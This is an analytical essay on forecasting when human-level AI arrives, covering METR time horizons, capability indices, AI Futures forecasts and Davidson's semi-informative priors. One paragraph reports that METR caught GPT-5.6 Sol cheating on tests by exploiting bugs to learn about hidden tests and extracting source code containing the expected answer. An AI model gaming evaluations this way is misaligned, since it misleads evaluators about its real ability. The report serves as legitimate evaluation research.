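To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the two ends of that interval are 15 months of progress apart. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

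The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the successful attempts at a task and treats the result as exact. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled. Those tasks would then be longer than they appear, and growth would have been faster than METR estimates. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

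An error of 2.3 times is about 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress, which is tolerable in a forecast of human-level AI. It would be a bigger problem if doublings did not all represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's public data, finds that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship bends between 2 and 30 minutes. A straight trend line fitted to models on both sides of that range may therefore mix easier doublings with harder ones.

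Cheating caused the largest discrepancy. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model exploited bugs to learn about hidden tests, and on one task extracted source code that contained the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treats these attempts. The gap is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. METR considered none of the values reliable, but judged from other evidence that the model was not far above the state of the art.

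### Tidy tasks and real work

Most employers would want a worker to succeed more than half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord stresses that 80% horizons are much shorter than 50% horizons. If an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours had the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate would halve with every 16 hours of task length, and it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. The logistic curve above gives 10 minutes. Both figures are calculated from models rather than measured, but someone who needs dependable work can expect to wait several more doublings than the headline date implies.

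The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues list the differences, and Witkin cites their list in *Against the METR graph* to criticize the study. A computer scores every task, which rules out work whose quality is a matter of judgement. The tasks involve no other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That seems too strong, since programmers are paid to do many tasks that a computer can check. But we cannot infer from the trend how soon AI will be able to do work that a computer can't check.

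*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

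Companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete its research tasks without help.

| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from such data that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times higher. Naam points out that steady exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings. He mainly argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than the METR trend, so the gap is widening.

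OpenAI's figures partly support him. If we fit METR's kind of curve to the two success rates for each month, using the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. But the curve is flatter in October, so the 80% horizon only rises from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents have become much more likely to complete long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Two points per month are very few for fitting a curve, and researchers may have given the agents harder problems as the agents improved.

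The level is lower partly because the tasks are timed differently. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. If so, a 16-hour METR task might take an OpenAI researcher under two hours. That would explain much of the difference at 50%, but not the factor of 33 at 80%.

### The Capabilities Index and the AGI score

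Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number. By Epoch's figures, the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The scale has no maximum and no score that represents human ability, so extrapolating the trend to 2030 doesn't show whether AI will have reached human level by then.

Forecasters therefore convert index points into time horizons. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings, or one every four months. That matches the METR trend but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured. The conversion is most tempting where METR has too few tasks to measure time horizons well. Anthropic calculates a version of the index for its own models, and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours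 used it to estimate that the strongest of them can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Nobody yet has the measurements to check whether the rule holds for long tasks.

A different kind of score includes human-level ability as a point on its scale. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI with at least as wide a range of mental abilities as a well-educated adult, and at least as much skill in each. It scores AI on ten abilities, using a theory that psychologists developed to classify human mental abilities. Each ability counts for up to 10%, and a total of 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

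OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, so the score rose by 12.4 points a year. At that rate the remaining 43 points take

$$\frac{43}{12.4} \approx 3.5 \text{ years,}$$

which gives early 2029. This is the same linear extrapolation that produced centuries from Hanson's survey. His typical respondent reported 5% in twenty years, or a quarter of a point a year, which is fifty times slower.

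Much of the difference between the forecasts comes from the period over which progress is measured. If we had measured from 1956, when AI research began as an organised field, progress would be 57% in 69 years. At that rate, the remaining 43% would take another 52 years, until 2077. Measuring only from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is no more reliable. The line between them, extended backwards, reaches zero in early 2021, when GPT-3 could already write passable essays. Progress on this score must therefore have been slower before 2023, and the rate may change again. Hanson's twenty years included little of the recent growth in computing, while the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall entirely within it.

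The two estimates also measure progress toward different endpoints. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a fixed list of abilities and tested AI systems against the level of an educated adult. Hanson's respondents had in mind the unsolved problems of a research field, which an educated adult may not be able to solve either.

Extrapolating the total score also ignores how unevenly the abilities improved. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics, where GPT-4 had 4 out of 10, and its score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7. But it did no better than GPT-4 on speed or on retrieving what it had learned, and both models scored 0 for storing new long-term memories. A forecaster who extrapolated each ability separately would get no date for those three. The 2029 date assumes that gains on one ability can make up for a lack of progress on another, but a system needs full marks on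 every ability to score 100%. Developers might solve the memory problem suddenly with one new technique, but forecasters can't predict when from the trend.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project tries to convert such trends into dates for specific events. Its model first estimates when a company will have an Automated Coder, defined as AI so useful that the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model then simulates how automating coding and research would change the pace of further progress.

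The model expresses the requirement for an Automated Coder as effective compute. This requirement was originally derived from time horizons, and the forecasters revised their estimates of the necessary horizon as new AI models appeared. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo reduced his from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges that there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder.

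The forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will get shorter. Suppose that year-long tasks are seven doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, they will take 28 months in total. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they will take 21 months. Even infinitely many doublings would then take only 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite on a definite date. This is less absurd than it sounds, since people may have something like an infinite horizon, in that somebody who can manage a project for a year can usually manage it for two.

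In August 2026 the forecasters added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers (coding uplift). The uplift method is simple enough to check by hand. It assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the requirement at 20x, so the wait is

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months,}$$

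or May 2028. The estimate of present uplift matters a great deal. A METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR itself thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x. With 1.04x, the same formula gives spring 2030, and with 4x it gives September 2027.

The August forecasts, which combine the full model with each forecaster's own judgement, gave these dates for an Automated Coder:

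| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They had the same model and largely the same evidence, and their 90% dates are forty years apart.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

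In November 2026 the three moved their forecasts much earlier because of a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index and estimated that since October 2025 scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's conclusion that a majority of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing research and development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more.)

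METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, so AI would contribute about 0.7 times the old rate. This fits the estimate adopted by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They consider this much more significant than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since researchers also wait for experiments, which faster coding does not shorten. In August, the chance of reaching this speed by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

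All of the November forecasters now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks and automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI is closer to what most people mean by human-level AI.

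| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth in the speedup that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Growth in the speedup per point of the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Linear growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |

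The agreement among these dates is less impressive than it seems. Most of the methods use figures from one company, several rely on what its employees say about their own productivity, and the last keeps only the simulations that agree with METR's estimate. If that estimate is wrong, several of the dates are wrong too. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

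The measured acceleration depends on how one estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports that the rate rose from about 15 index points a year to about 29, and that METR's alternative assumptions gave speedups ranging from 1.1 times, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times. Mowshowitz notes that results from the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate. The case for a faster trend therefore relies on unreleased models. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR saw three that were better than any public model.

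The share of the acceleration due to AI is even harder to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thinks that other causes, such as hiring or new data, probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. But Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He also thinks that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors. These explanations are compatible with METR's, but each would reduce the share due to AI.

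The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff. But the agents are much better at some parts of the job than others. They succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models.

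METR has also compared the cost of progress by AI and by people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly \$2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to \$10,000 each to improve on a version that volunteers had already optimised. The best model gained about 1.5%, and agents brought more improvement for the money than people only on budgets up to \$3,300. The strongest models in the test were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which are older than the ones behind METR's estimate for Anthropic, so the result could already be out of date.

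Even a confirmed doubling of speed would not prove that the trend will keep getting steeper. If progress continues at twice the old rate, the 28 months in the earlier example become 14. The time would be shorter if better AI keeps making research faster, and longer if the easy improvements run out. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Its estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where developers can check answers automatically and train the model to do better. Choosing what to study next is not such a task, and a wrong choice can take months to discover.

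## Estimating a yearly chance of arrival from decades of research

Forecasts based on computing power or task length require someone to guess a target. Tom Davidson tried to avoid this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing the field uses, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

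Someone who knows nothing about chess programs or language models can only treat each year of research as a trial that could have produced AGI and did not, and use those failures to estimate the chance of AGI in the next year. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (Epoch AI, 2022) describes this model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, each of which either succeeds or fails.

### Laplace's rule

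The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance is the same every day and that we start with no idea what it is, so we treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

For AGI, let $q$ be the unknown chance of success in any one year. The probability that the first $n$ years all fail is the average of $(1-q)^n$ over all values of $q$:

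$$\int_0^1 (1-q)^n \, dq = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

In the same way, the probability that the first $n+m$ years all fail is $1/(n+m+1)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next $m$ years fail if the first $n$ have:

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. The formula puts the chance of no arrival in that time at 65/81, or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

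Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule implies that researchers starting in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance of building it within ten. These figures also depend on the arbitrary choice of one-year trials. The chance within ten years is 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month.

The length of a trial hardly affects the figure for 2036, because after so many failures the chance is always close to 16/(64+16). This shows a deeper problem with Laplace's rule, which lowers the chance of success only because of the time already spent without it. Davidson compares this to seeing a building that has stood for a month and guessing that it will stand for one more. But we know that most buildings last much longer, just as we know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

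### Adding what we know about ambitious projects

Davidson keeps Laplace's calculation but lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance, $p$. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is a probability assigned before considering certain evidence, and this one reflects how long ambitious technologies usually take but not anything AI has achieved.

Laplace's rule works as if we had already seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. Davidson keeps the imaginary success and adds imaginary failures until successes make up a share $p$ of the total. With $p = 1/300$, that means one success and 299 failures. After $n$ real failures, the chance of success in the next year is

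$$\frac{1}{1/p + n}.$$

To find the chance that the next $m$ years all fail, we multiply their separate chances of failure. Each denominator cancels with the following numerator, which leaves

$$\frac{1/p + n - 1}{1/p + n + m - 1}.$$

If $p$ is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. With $p = 1/300$, $n = 64$ and $m = 16$, the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by then is about 4%.

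In this calculation, 64 years of failure only lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries should not be surprised that it did not arrive in a few decades. Davidson concludes that the long record of failure cannot justify a chance of 1% by 2036, and that sceptics who give that figure must have thought AGI extremely hard before anyone tried. A first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5% by 2036, and it would give almost the same if research had begun in 2000.

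With $p = 1/300$, the formula also gives a median date of 2383, because the chance of failure falls to one half after another 363 years. This is very close to the date of 2392 that AI Impacts calculated from Hanson's survey, though the two methods are unrelated. Their near-term forecasts differ greatly. Linear extrapolation from 5% of the distance to human level in twenty years leaves AI far from that level in 2036, while Davidson's isolated forecaster doesn't know how far AI has come and must allow for an early success.

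A forecaster can also change the number of imaginary successes. The fewer there are, the more each failure lowers the yearly chance. Suppose that the first-year chance is 1 in 100 and fifty years have failed. The yearly chance falls to 1 in 150 with one imaginary success, 1 in 600 with a tenth of one, and 1 in 105 with ten. Davidson finds one success the most reasonable and would accept anything from half a success to one. With $p = 1/300$, using half a success instead of one lowers the chance of arrival by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%, so this choice matters much less than $p$.

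### Where the first-year chance comes from

Davidson used four comparisons to choose $p$.

| Comparison | Evidence | First-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years | above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | ten candidates, of which he expects fewer than 0.5 to succeed in a decade | below 1/100 |
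| Developments that transformed work and society | two in all of history | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | about 1/170 |

The comparison with proving theorems has the best data but is the least relevant, since proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Davidson considers the first comparison the most relevant, but his 11 examples are all successes, and including failed projects would lower the estimated chance. He tried to correct for this in the cautious reading.

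He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, "perhaps higher". This range gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of arrival by 2036. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. A factor of three either side of 1/300 covers most of his range, so the comparisons do little more than exclude extreme values.

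### Counting researchers or computing instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. If the field grows by the same percentage each year, every year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

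He assumed that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, and set the chance per trial so that such a field would get the same forecast as before. But the number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year. At that rate each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary ones, so the 64 failed years become about 159, and the 16 years to come become about 40. The chance of arrival by 2036 is then

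$$1 - \frac{300+159-1}{300+159+40-1} \approx 8\%.$$

Faster growth also gives past failures more weight, but with such a low first-year chance, the extra future trials matter more.

In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson based his conversion between research and computing on the 44-fold gain in efficiency from the image-classifier study that Cotra also used. The total amount of AI research had roughly doubled over the same seven years, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing. The result is 7% if the largest training run of 2036 costs \$100 million and 13% if it costs \$100 billion.

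He also tried Cotra's biological quantities. One version assumes an even chance of AGI by the time developers use as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime ($10^{24}$ FLOP), and another by the time they use as much as evolution did ($10^{41}$ FLOP). Oddly, the evolution version gives the higher probability of AGI by 2036, about 17% compared with 12%. It includes hardly any failures, because its count starts only when developers can afford $10^{21}$ FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized program for two weeks and fix its errors. The lifetime version counts failures from 1956 and gave a probability of about 50% for AGI by 2020.

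| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's combined estimate of the chance of AGI is 8% by 2036 (with a range of 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100. He gave each way of counting a starting weight of 30% and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights for the failure to develop AGI by 2020, because versions that had given it a high chance of arriving by then deserve less trust. For example, a forecaster might start with equal weights on first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. After 64 years without AGI, the weights are 7%, 36% and 56%, and the chance by 2036 is 5.4% instead of the 9.5% that equal weights would give.

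### When the count should begin

The starting date of 1956 is debatable. The count could instead begin in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, or around 1650, when philosophers began trying to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols. It could even begin with the first societies, because people have arguably been trying to automate their work since then. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for each starting date, counting each year as one trial.

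| First-year chance | From 2000 | From 1956 | From 1650 | From 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

Davidson rejects the last column because a year in the Bronze Age brought much less technological progress than a year today. When he weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139–220 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1/300, this gives about 3%. The weighting deals well with very early start dates, but late ones remain a problem for anyone who thinks AGI is fairly easy, since moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the result in the top row from 12% to 19%.

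A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, objecting that it makes no sense to speak of a first trial, let alone to give it a probability that affects every later one. Davidson anticipates part of this objection in his report. He points out that the formula can be treated as a probability distribution over the total number of years AGI might take, without any mention of trials, and that dividing the years more finely does not change the results. The forecaster then doesn't need a literal first trial, but still has to say how probable early success was in 1956.

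A constant yearly chance is also unrealistic, because nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested models in which researchers have to complete several independent tasks. He kept the chance of success within the first hundred years at 25%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and to 6.9% with a hundred. The increase occurs because these models shift probability from the early years to later ones.

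These models assume only that at least one task remains. If we knew that three independent tasks remained, and applied Laplace's rule to each, the chance of completing all of them by 2036 would be 20% cubed, or 0.8%. To use that figure, a forecaster would have to know which tasks AI had completed, and Davidson set out to exclude that kind of evidence.

Another worry is that the method would give a sizeable probability to anything people have long sought, such as the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that no serious scientific field is trying to make one, that the search began much earlier, and that the stone is much more likely to be impossible than human-level AI. These distinctions are sensible, but they come from the forecaster's judgment rather than the formula. Robin Hanson, who reviewed the report before publication, opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*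 (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions throughout the text. The 8% depends on a first-year chance, a start date, a conversion rate between research and computing, and a guess at spending in 2036, none of which follows from the mathematics.

### Visible progress

The most obvious objection is that the method ignores what AI can do. Davidson agrees that for some people this is the most important evidence, and that a forecaster who can measure progress toward a goal may not need his method. He offers the result as a starting point that forecasters should raise or lower based on other evidence.

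In 2021 he thought that such evidence lowered the chance of AGI in the next few years, because AI was so far from general ability. As a simple correction, he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Those years have now passed without AGI, so the lower figure is the method's updated forecast.

Evidence since then has mostly favored an earlier arrival. To raise the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.6% to 50%, a forecaster must think that recent progress was about 21 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it will not. That ratio is large but not outlandish for evidence as varied as language models' results on mathematics, programming and analogies. The AI Futures forecasters, who give a 35–65% chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, need much stronger evidence. With a first-year chance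 of 1/300, the chance of arrival in 2027 is 1 in 370, and raising it to 50% takes evidence that is 369 times as likely if AGI arrives that year as if it does not.

### What six more failures show

If we count 2026 as another failure, there have been 70 failed years. With $p = 1/300$, the yearly chance has fallen from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, and the chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%. Nearly all of the second drop comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen. The chance over the next sixteen years, up to 2042, is still 4.2%.

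The failures also tell us very little about which first-year chance was right.

| View at the end of 2020 | Chance of no AGI in 2021–2026 |
|---|---|
| First-year chance of 1/1,000 | 99.4% |
| First-year chance of 1/300 | 98.4% |
| Laplace's rule | 91.5% |
| A fixed 10% every year | 53% |

Someone who was undecided between Laplace's rule and a first-year chance of 1 in 300 should now favour 1 in 300 by 52% to 48%. Someone who was undecided between 1 in 300 and a fixed 10% a year should favour 1 in 300 by 65% to 35%, so a few years without AGI are some evidence against the view that it would arrive very soon. Small chances are much harder to tell apart. If the yearly chance were constant, it would take about three centuries without AGI to favour 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 300 by two to one.

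The years since 2020 are more informative about Davidson's assumptions about computing. In his cautious case, he assumed that by 2036 spending would reach \$100 million and the price of computing would fall a hundredfold, which together would make the largest training run about 2,200 times bigger. At the 3.6x yearly growth Epoch has measured, training runs grew by that much in the six years to 2026. By this count, developers have already run all the trials he expected by 2036. Under his model, those trials had only about a 7% chance of producing AGI, so their failure is also unsurprising. If computing kept growing at the same rate for another ten years, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 10%.

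A single technology is not much of a test of the method, because it arrives only once. Davidson suggested applying the method to technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, and checking whether about as many arrived as the method would have predicted. He left this for future research.

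## What past predictions of arrival dates show

People have been predicting the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 of these predictions in *How We're Predicting AI*, taking them from 257 statements about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. They concluded that people tend to choose a date 15 to 25 years ahead and that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, but the claim about experts was based on a spreadsheet error.

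### A preference for twenty years

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint when someone gave a range, and the 50% year when someone gave probabilities. If someone had predicted only partial AI or only superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it. He also had to decide whether a phrase such as "during this century" meant a range or a deadline. Gaps of fifty years between the resulting dates were common, and seven of the dates were later than 2100.

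Even so, 34 of the 95 predictions gave a date 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala mention the cynical explanation that predicting a date about twenty years away makes the predictor's work seem important now but cannot embarrass them during their present career. They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the expected death.

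They had reasons to expect experts in particular to predict poorly. Research on expertise finds that people judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, while someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may never find out. The kind of work that remains also matters. Managers are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take if it mostly needs effort and money, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

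Researchers still disagree about whether present methods are enough to reach AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results of an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. About 52% thought that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought present methods are enough, and 26% thought they might be. If the majority is right, the trends in computing and task length capture only part of the progress needed.

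### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made a mistake in comparing predictions by experts and non-experts. They had reported nearly the same pattern of dates in 62 expert predictions and 33 non-expert ones, and took this as a sign that experts add nothing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that their published data did not record who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and one was headed "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that label, so someone had evidently read the column as a list of experts.

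The label seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition alone and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who gave an argument would have counted as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both work on AI, were in that group. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber were in both groups because they had given reasons only some of the time. Such duplicates made up a little over a tenth of the data.

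Grace did not have time to reclassify everyone, but Armstrong counted the predictions again using four groups. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

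The groups' predictions no longer look alike. AGI researchers predicted dates 10 to 25 years ahead twice as often as other AI researchers and four times as often as the last group. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but thought every group except the last still preferred this range to other dates.

In the 2012 study, 36% of the dates were 16 to 25 years ahead, but the recount gives the same percentage for a wider range, which is slightly odd. If both counts used the same predictions, nobody would have chosen a date 10 to 15 years ahead. Armstrong may have used AI Impacts' edited version of the data.

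The recount doesn't show that experts predict better. AGI researchers may expect AI sooner because they know more, or they may have joined the field because they already expected it soon. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that selection for optimism moves a group's median date about two decades earlier. The original finding wouldn't have shown that experts know nothing either, since non-experts might have repeated what experts told them.

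### Why every expired prediction has failed

By 2012 the dates of 15 predictions had passed. The people who made them had looked about as far ahead as other forecasters, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent predictions might suffer from the same errors. Everyone whose predicted date for human-level AI has passed was wrong, but that does not show that the people predicting it now are wrong too.

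Until human-level AI exists, every prediction that has come due must have failed, so these failures don't show how accurate the forecasters are as a group or how far off human-level AI is. Suppose fifty forecasters in 2000 each chose a different year from 2001 to 2050, and human-level AI arrives in 2027. The group's median date would be off by less than two years, which would be remarkably good. Yet at the end of 2026, anyone checking the record would find 26 failures and no successes. They would find the same 26 failures if human-level AI were going to arrive in 2150.

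All those predictions failed because nobody has built human-level AI yet. That fact is some evidence against people who expected it soon, but it doesn't become stronger each time we find another failed prediction. Suppose someone in 1952 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within twenty years, and did so again in 1972 and 1992. Even if those odds were right each time, there was a one in eight chance that it wouldn't arrive by 2012. We might trust this person somewhat less, but the three misses wouldn't prove that they were foolish or that their next forecast was wrong.

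A list of failed predictions also gives a false impression of what people used to think, because it overrepresents those who expected AI early. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050, for example, could not have counted as a failure in 2012. AI Impacts thinks public statements have a similar bias because optimistic predictions are more likely to be published, and estimates that this makes recorded statements less than a decade too optimistic.

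Many researchers in the early 1970s did not share the period's bold promises about AI. In a survey from that time, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists, most of them working in or near the field, when machines would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Hardly any expected this within ten years, and most of the answers were divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Those who answered "more than 50 years" have not been proved wrong.

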